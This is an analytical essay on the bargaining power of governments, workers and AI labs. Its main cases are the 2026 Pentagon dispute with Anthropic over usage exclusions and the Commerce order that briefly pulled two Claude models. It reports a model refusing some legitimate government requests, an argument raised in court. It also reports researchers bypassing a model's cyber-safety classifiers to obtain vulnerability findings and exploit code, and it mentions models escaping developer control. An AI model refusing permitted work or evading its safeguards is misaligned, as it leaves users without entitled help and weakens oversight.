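In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft and demanded that the directors who had dismissed him resign. Ilya Sutskever, one of those directors, signed their letter. The threat worked because Microsoft's job offer covered employees who needed visa sponsorship, and a company without its researchers would have been worth little to the board. The staff also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and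 a collapse would probably have ended the sale. Many more employees supported Nvidia's open letter, but they made up a smaller share of the workforce, and the company kept reporting record revenue without Huang, so its directors had less to fear in the short run.

Staff can also change the agreements a firm makes with its government. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it wouldn't renew the contract. The Pentagon found other suppliers, including Palantir. But Google dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with Israel, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

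In Nash's model, the possibility of resignations makes certain terms worse for the firm. Suppose the Pentagon wants a clause that is worth 10 to it, but researchers would leave over the clause and the firm would lose 15. Together the two sides would be 5 worse off with the clause, so both would do better with a deal that left it out and compensated the Pentagon in some other way. The Pentagon would insist only if it doubted that the researchers would leave, or if it could hire another firm whose researchers did not object.

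In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI workers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Signing a letter risks much less than resigning, and 1,100 people are a small part of an industry in which OpenAI alone employs thousands. But workers who want the same rules for every lab avoid a problem Google's protesters had, which was that the work went to a competitor. Four months later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly asking for stricter rules, though they had other reasons to do so and nobody has shown that the letter influenced them.

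| Input | Who controls it | How quickly they could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips for American data centres | Nvidia and a few other American designers, and TSMC as manufacturer | Months, as customers work through deliveries already made |
| New chips for data centres abroad | US Commerce Department | At once, by letter or new rule |
| Chips already installed abroad | The owner, subject to American rules on their use | No remote switch; 90 days for existing services to Chinese companies to get a licence |
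| Rented computing | Cloud companies and other owners of chips | 90 days under Anthropic's xAI contracts, years under most of its others |
| Electricity for new sites | States, utilities and counties | At once, by pausing approvals |
| Electricity for running sites | Utilities and grid operators | Minutes in an emergency, otherwise slowly because of contracts and regulation |
| Foreign researchers | Federal government, through visas and export rules | Days for an order, up to 60 days after an H-1B worker leaves a job |
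| All researchers | The researchers themselves | Days, if another employer is ready to hire them |

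## Whether punishment works: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon was only a small customer of Anthropic and controlled none of its chips, electricity or researchers. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supplied most of Anthropic's computing power, also sold to the American military, as did many of Anthropic's clients. When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the armed forces could use Claude, officials tried to make those companies choose between the two. Anthropic sued in two courts, so much of the dispute is on the public record.

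### From a contract to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance from the Pentagon after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the undisputed facts in the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Anthropic gave military users more freedom than the public, including for offensive cyber operations, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision.

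Both exclusions existed only in the contract. Anthropic handed over a finished model, could not see what military users asked it, and could not alter it or shut it down afterwards.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon AI contract, so any later exception for Anthropic would have broken a department-wide rule.

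Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, exchanged draft contract language from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its users intended. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If so, it was a poor offer for a military, because an operation might be over before anyone answered.

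Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said plenty of other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the court treated it as undisputed. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

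### The ban and the paperwork that followed

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The ban would have covered Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, so it was by far the most dangerous part of the punishment.

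The formal justification came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determinations under the two supply chain statutes on 3 March. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and complained that the company had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

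By then the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other civilian agencies had stopped using Claude or begun to, though none of them had taken part in the dispute over weapons.

### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims.

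Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Under free speech law, once a company shows that its public statements were a substantial reason for a penalty, officials must prove that they would have imposed it anyway. Lin thought they couldn't prove this. The Pentagon had accepted the same two exclusions for two years while praising Claude, and nobody in the record had called Anthropic untrustworthy until the dispute reached the newspapers. Trump and Hegseth had also announced the punishment on social media, criticizing the company's ideology and arrogance, before anyone had written the risk assessment.

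The Pentagon replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. But its lawyers had also said that Anthropic could secretly change how Claude behaves, whatever the contract's terms. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing on 27 February. On her reading, the threat was badly designed as well as unlawful, because a company has little reason to give way if it expects to be punished regardless.

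The government's lawyers had also dropped their claim that Anthropic had a hidden way into Claude once the Pentagon was running it, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin held that Anthropic had a right to notice and a chance to respond before the penalty. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and it lost against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps.

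The order also struck down final decisions by eight other agencies to drop Claude, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the exclusion under the 2018 statute separately, in Washington. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, upheld it on 25 September over the dissent of Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson. The majority asked whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, a much easier test for a government to pass than the one Lin applied to the speech claim. Katsas had indicated his view at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes him saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

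The statute covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas reasoned that a company which trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating how it functions, whatever the company's motives. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he therefore considered the risk a "certainty", although he accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions". The majority feared the results in combat, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail.

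The two courts drew opposite conclusions from much of the same evidence.

- Claude had turned down some government requests, including ones about threat assessments and classified documents, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). For the majority, this showed that it might refuse again. Lin examined refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the commercial version and that Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem.
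- The majority accepted that Anthropic had objected to a military operation, which press reports in the record identify as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In Lin's account, an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in a comment to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.
- Katsas and Rao thought it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could issue new versions. Lin noted that a new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

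Anthropic seems to have the stronger argument on the last point, because the Pentagon can decline any version that fails its tests. The majority had a fair argument about refusals, because testing can't cover every order a commander might give, and a model that refuses one legitimate task in a thousand could do so at a terrible moment. But the contract's two exclusions did not cause the refusals at the health agency, and OpenAI's or Google's models could refuse a task too.

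Henderson argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed before it in the statute. In her view, the statute doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the majority's reading would also make a logistics company a risk for refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company for threatening to cut off access over unpaid bills.

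The rulings interpret different statutes, so both can stand, but they conflict on why the government acted. Katsas and Rao attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, while Lin attributed the measures before her to the company's public criticism. Both explanations may be partly right. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own systems, but it is a much weaker explanation for why housing and health officials had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

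| Measure | Whom it bound | Position after the September ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | All federal agencies | Judge Lin had blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban on any business with Anthropic | Every company that does business with the military | Judge Lin had blocked it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | Judge Lin had struck it down |
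| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | In force |

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. They pointed out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and called the sequence "conclusion first and justification later", according to MeriTalk. They also warned that no AI company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might bring a designation. Haines, Sullivan and Rice served Democratic presidents, but the group also included people who had served Republicans.

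In its November opposition, the administration argued that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, Foretek reported. That is hard to accept because the panel split over what the statute means. The exclusion remains in force while the judges decide whether to rehear the case.

### What each side could fairly demand

The best case for the Pentagon is Thompson's point that elected officials should control the military, which doesn't depend on Claude being dangerous. Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, so a supplier that adds its own limits is overriding their judgement. A dispute over how the supplier interprets a phrase such as "mass surveillance" could also arise in the middle of an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, raised the problem of reliability in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s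 Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), objecting to an essential supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". But he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

Anthropic's answer starts from the same concession. If a company may decline, the government's remedy is to buy from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to make easy. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but it normally can't order the supplier's other customers to leave too. Trump and Hegseth could do that only because they were using public power, and according to Lin, the Constitution limits how officials may use that power against a critic.

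The Pentagon's argument justifies ending its own contract, and probably also keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, since a missile designer could run into the same restrictions. It doesn't justify the wider ban. Thompson predicted that the government would destroy Anthropic if the company refused to submit, but that prediction depended on the wider ban, because losing the Pentagon as a customer would not have destroyed the company.

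### What the punishment cost Anthropic

The punishment failed to get Anthropic to drop either exclusion. The company had given up its other restrictions during ordinary negotiations, before anyone threatened it. Amodei kept working on contract language after the ban, but the two sides never signed, and the exclusions were still in place when the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The contract itself was trivial by then. It was worth $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, which Anthropic earned in about 13 hours at its pace in the third quarter of 2026.

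The company was more worried about the rest of its business. Its executives told Lin that more than 100 corporate customers had contacted it in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. If all the measures stood, Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and its total 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". In September, Reuters reported that the company said the designation had already cost it billions. The court record is better evidence of customers' alarm than of losses on that scale, because customers who ask anxious questions may not cancel their contracts. Anthropic also had a legal incentive to claim large losses.

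Meanwhile, Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) grew nearly fivefold in little more than seven months. The company put it at $14 billion in mid-February, and its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion works out at about $68 billion a year.

Growth like that doesn't show that the punishment cost Anthropic little, because nobody knows what the company would have earned without the dispute. If it lost $1 billion of sales in the third quarter, in line with its warning of a loss of several billion over the year, its revenue would otherwise have grown 5.1 times since February instead of 4.8. No one reading its accounts would notice that difference, but the sales lost in that one quarter would be ten times the Pentagon contract's maximum annual value.

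Two other things make the figures harder to interpret. Computing power limited how much Anthropic could sell, so it could probably sell a departing client's capacity to another client. Losing a client would cost it more once chips were plentiful. The quarrel also won Anthropic sympathy, and on 28 February Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Some new subscribers may therefore have come because of the punishment, and their payments would partly hide what it cost Anthropic elsewhere.

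Most importantly, the harshest part of the punishment hardly took effect. Lin's injunction came less than four weeks after Hegseth's ban, and the company has earned its revenue since then under the narrower exclusion. Even that exclusion was slow to take effect. The Pentagon's technology chief insisted in March that the ban stood despite the injunction, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, but there was still no formal exclusion order in mid-October. Contractors whose agreements contain the relevant clauses may now have to report any use of Claude in Pentagon work and remove it if told to. Any resulting losses would come too late to appear in the third-quarter accounts.

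In Nash's terms, Anthropic's fallback fell much less than Hegseth's announcement implied, and its private business was growing fast enough to raise that fallback again, so the company could afford to refuse. A smaller lab that made half its sales to defence contractors, or one whose lawyers took six months to win an injunction, might have had to sign within weeks.

### The terms other labs accepted

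Other labs gave the Pentagon most of what Anthropic had refused, but some had done so before the punishment. Four days before the ban, Axios reported that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" of its models in classified systems. Hegseth's 24 February remark about other suppliers suggests that he already knew he could get the clause he wanted from other companies.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. The contract language it published allows the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes". The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and OpenAI said it holds the military to those rules as they stood at signing. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause in early March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It kept control of its safety software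 by supplying the models only through the cloud. Altman admitted that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked soon afterwards, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

Google followed in April with a classified contract that, according to The Information, allows "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the models are not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with a group of suppliers that included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

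| Company | Permitted uses | Limits on surveillance and weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most military uses, under a list of terms | Two outright exclusions |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Contract clauses built largely on existing law and policy, plus its own safety software |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | A statement of intended use, with no veto |
| xAI, as reported | All lawful use | None reported |

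So the Pentagon failed to get its terms from Anthropic but got nearly the terms it wanted from three other suppliers. OpenAI's contract suggests that some limits were still negotiable, as long as the Pentagon kept the final say over what counts as lawful. The remaining difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms has a large effect, though the wording is similar. If the Pentagon's lawyers decided that a new form of data analysis was legal, OpenAI would have to argue from the text of its surveillance clause, while Anthropic could point to a flat prohibition.

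### Whether other firms learned to give way

None of this shows that the punishment made the other labs agree. xAI had already accepted. OpenAI and Google had commercial reasons to take the work, and Hegseth had made the clause compulsory in January, so they would probably have faced the same demand if Anthropic had quietly walked away. Fear of punishment may still have made them ask for less, but outsiders can't distinguish a lab that wanted an outright exclusion and decided not to request one from a lab that never wanted one.

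Some of their employees and allies were less quiet. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic on 22 April, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google and another from trade associations that count Google among their members. It lists one brief for the Pentagon. Objecting through a trade association is less risky for a company because it doesn't have to face Hegseth alone. The associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or hearing. This is direct evidence of fear, but it is weak evidence of what any member conceded because of it.

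The negotiating drafts would be better evidence. If OpenAI or Google asked for firm exclusions in January and dropped them in March without getting a better price or other concession in return, deterrence would be the most likely explanation. Most of those drafts are secret, but congressional committees under Democratic control could demand them from the Pentagon after January 2027. Emails in which a lab's executives discussed what happened to Anthropic would be even stronger evidence.

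A ruling by the full D.C. Circuit could also test whether the threat of punishment has kept other labs from asking for exclusions. If the court adopted Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would keep its "any lawful use" clause but lose the easiest legal means of punishing a company that rejected it. Labs that then asked for exclusions at their next renewal would have been holding back. If they kept signing the same terms, they were probably willing to accept them all along. If the Pentagon ever signs a new agreement with Anthropic that keeps both exclusions, other suppliers will have learned that a company can refuse, spend most of a year in court and still get its terms.

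## What the June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models achieved

The Commerce Department got Anthropic to withdraw its two best models in one evening, whereas the Pentagon spent much of 2026 in court with the company and never got it to give up its two exclusions. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

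### Three days on the market

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They are built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

The letter covered foreigners living in the United States and, through the deemed export rule, Anthropic's own foreign staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that it did not order a general shutdown. But the company had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone and left its older models on sale. According to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), this was apparently the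 first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more companies access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, though it had no specific authority to block a release, as Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei also resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before 12 June, the government sent the letter in response to a refusal.

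### Whether the safeguards had failed

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers, who had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

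Anthropic then tested the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the exploit, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, keeping Fable from foreigners denied attackers only what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic also reported that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

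All of this comes from Anthropic, the company under restriction, and its tests could not settle the government's reasonable worry. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and Fable is the same model behind filters. Officials who learned of one small hole in the filters could not rule out that someone would soon find a larger one. Nobody had found one by 30 June, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

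The order's legal basis was weaker. In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned Lutnick about it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They understood that the Commerce Department had relied on a rule against exports that foreign military intelligence might use, and asked what facts supported applying that rule. They also asked why the department had not gone through the interagency review and public notice that Congress requires before officials restrict exports of an emerging technology, and whether freely available models could do the same things as Fable.

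### What each side gave up

On 26 June Lutnick gave more than 100 American companies and agencies access to Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He did not mention Fable in his letter. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users around the world regained access to Fable on 1 July.

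In return Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless programming requests. It also made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, with Anthropic engineers to help officials test them;
- prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and advance copies of its reports on misuse;
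- staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research;
- work with officials and rival firms on a voluntary security standard.

For nearly two years, Anthropic had already been letting officials test models before release, so the computing power and dedicated staff look like the main new concessions. None of the published commitments mentions the Pentagon's dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

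Commerce dropped the licence requirement, but it did not concede that the order was unlawful or mistaken, and it could send a similar letter at any time. It also kept some informal influence. On the day the requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before giving Mythos 5 to more partners, including foreign ones.

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March but negotiated with Commerce in June, probably because the two departments had different powers over it. The Pentagon mainly controlled its own purchases, whereas Commerce could stop all foreign sales and courts were unlikely to block it. Anthropic had also just filed for its share sale, and investors would have had trouble valuing a company whose best product was illegal to sell abroad. According to Fortune (2026), Brown, a co-founder, led the talks with Lutnick while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction.

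### Who bore the cost

Anthropic's direct loss was probably modest. Kahn (2026) put the company on course for $65 billion in annual revenue that August. At that rate, 18 days of total sales would be about $3.2 billion. The actual loss must have been a small part of that, because Anthropic was probably earning less in June, customers could still pay for its older models, and Fable had been on sale for only three days.

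Some customers said they had suffered more. Legion, a start-up that makes legal software, sued the Commerce Department on 23 June (Business Today, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department*, 2026). It argued that each day without Fable eroded its chances of survival (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). This is hard to believe in full, because Legion had presumably survived without the model until 9 June. But a company that had rebuilt its product around Fable in the three days it was available, or promised it to clients, could well have been in trouble. Fable came back eight days after Legion sued, much sooner than a court would probably have ruled.

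Allied governments and their security agencies also lost access, and they had no part in the negotiations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had set back allies' cyber defences. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Austria's invitation to Anthropic came two days after American institutions got Mythos 5 back. Semafor also reported an American worry that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. The harm to Washington is harder to measure, but the administration wants foreign buyers to choose American AI over Chinese, and the June order gave them a good reason to keep a second supplier.

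### OpenAI and Executive Order 14409

The June order seems to have influenced OpenAI too, although the government sent it no such letter. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. The government had asked it to do so, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI may have wanted a cautious launch anyway, since GPT-5.6 was powerful and Anthropic had itself staged the release of Mythos. But OpenAI agreed while its main competitor's best product was off the market, so it knew what might happen if it refused.

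Before the order against Anthropic's models, the administration seemed to favour cooperation. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on promoting advanced AI innovation and security, which set up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had worked with several agencies for ten weeks as they developed the approach behind it. On 10 June Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his view that the executive order should go further and make testing mandatory. Two days later Commerce used an export law to do something like what he had asked for, but without the tests or the procedure.

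The order left the labs subject to a power with no published criteria. Many AI executives had backed Trump because he promised to leave the industry alone. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by late June some were telling Politico that his improvised controls did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. They had an interest in exaggerating the harm, though several had more to lose by annoying the White House.

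### Proposals for a power to block models

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order did not meet that standard. It has since made three proposals for such a process, which differ considerably.

| | Who could act | Who would decide | What would justify it | What it could stop |
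|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Unpublished evidence of a bypass | Access by foreign nationals |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Commerce Department only | Federal judges in Washington | Imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of 50 people killed or seriously injured | Release or continued operation |
| Anthropic's letter to California | State attorney general | A court | Near-term risk of catastrophic harm | Release, use inside the company or further work |
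| Amodei's November essay | A qualified agency | The agency, under a set procedure | Capabilities above a threshold without matching safeguards | Training, use inside the company or release |

The draft federal bill leaked to Politico in the autumn. It would allow a model to be halted only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick would have needed to persuade a judge that Fable was about to cause harm on that scale. A few minor vulnerabilities that other models could find would almost certainly not have been enough, and the Pentagon could not have used the bill at all.

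On 29 September the administration chose a different arrangement, a voluntary White House accord signed by the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It gives officials no power to block a model and doesn't protect companies from another letter. The accord suits the president, who wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Under Nash's model, he has good reason to prefer it to a statute, because legal thresholds and court review would take away some of the threats he can make now.

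Meanwhile, in a letter of 15 October, Anthropic responded to an order by California Governor Gavin Newsom, who had asked a working group how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Anthropic agreed that every leading lab should be able to shut down its models quickly, but warned that a law covering only shutdowns could give false comfort. OpenAI sent its recommendations five days later. It supported shutdown controls and safety auditors inside the labs, but not court orders to block risky models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*.

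Amodei asked for more on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted risk assessments before a lab trains a frontier model or uses it internally, compulsory government tests, and outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access. He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. His fifth and last principle goes well beyond the draft bill by letting an agency stop a model that is too capable for its safeguards, even if nobody can show an imminent danger. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and does not want it to exempt firms from lawsuits.

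Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports.

The labs may have been responding to the Democrats' victory that month, which had made safety legislation more likely and given them good reason to help write it. But Amodei had been arguing since September, before the election, that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up.

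### Whether the firms want rules that suit them

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has accused Anthropic since 2025 of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a partisan account, quotes his prediction that models would queue for approval as drivers do at a licensing office while China pulled ahead. Kahn answers that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

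A lab might accept a testing queue even if it lost more days that way than to sudden shutdowns. Suppose one launch in five led to an 18-day shutdown like Fable's, for an average delay of 3.6 days per launch. A law that made every model wait 30 days for testing would delay the lab more than eight times as long. The lab should therefore prefer the law only if a day of sudden shutdown hurts it more than eight days of planned waiting. That is possible, because a shutdown breaks products that customers have already built and hits one lab while its competitors keep selling, whereas a testing queue delays the competitors too.

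Critics object to that advantage. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post, relays the more specific charge that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress counts any model trained with at least 10^25 operations as a frontier model. Today's leading models use about 10^27, so the rules would reach companies training with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. Amodei replies that the regulation his company supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". The threshold is a fair test of that reply, since Anthropic would lose nothing by raising it if the company doesn't want to burden smaller firms.

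On other points the evidence is more favourable to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that in July Amodei denied ever having advocated a ban on models with published weights, which compete with Anthropic's. However, Anthropic was the most prominent lab not to sign an industry letter defending those models. Hot Air suspects that the outside evaluators would be friends of Anthropic. But in its letter to California, Anthropic proposed that labs pay into a state-run fund, so that no lab would pay its own auditors. Truthout reports that under the federal draft the labs might pay the evaluators' salaries, which would be a much weaker safeguard.

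Anthropic also said on 30 November that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and put new frontier releases on hold. Doing so just to win an argument would risk its competitive position, since Amodei says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Sceptics online replied that the company had simply missed its schedule and was asking Congress to make everyone else wait. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell which account is true, though an evaluator with an employee's access could.

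Others think the proposals are too weak. The blogger thezvi considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Truthout's article treats the 50-casualty threshold as lax. The proposals can be both too weak and too burdensome, because a rule can burden a small company and still be too light to stop a large one.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but says nothing about the officials who would have the power to halt it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The June order makes that a practical worry. Anthropic's earlier proposals addressed it by sending each case to a judge, but the November essay puts more trust in an agency. Amodei shares some of this concern. He told CBS in September that one government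 could abuse the technology as easily as one company could, and that he would prefer joint oversight by several democracies (quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*).

None of the labs' proposals would bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants to slow those developers by limiting their chips, and he and OpenAI both support three bills to do that. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips abroad, another would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment for China, and the third would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there for 18 months. The ban would also leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the start of December, lawmakers were negotiating to add the three bills to a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year. Congress could therefore grant Amodei's request to restrict Nvidia and the makers of chip equipment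 before his request for a power to block his own models, which had no such deadline.

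## Whether a government could replace an AI firm or take it over

A government loses little by blocking a lab's models or barring the lab from contracts if it can soon get equally good AI another way. It could buy from a rival lab or take over the lab it is in a dispute with.

### How long one company has stayed ahead

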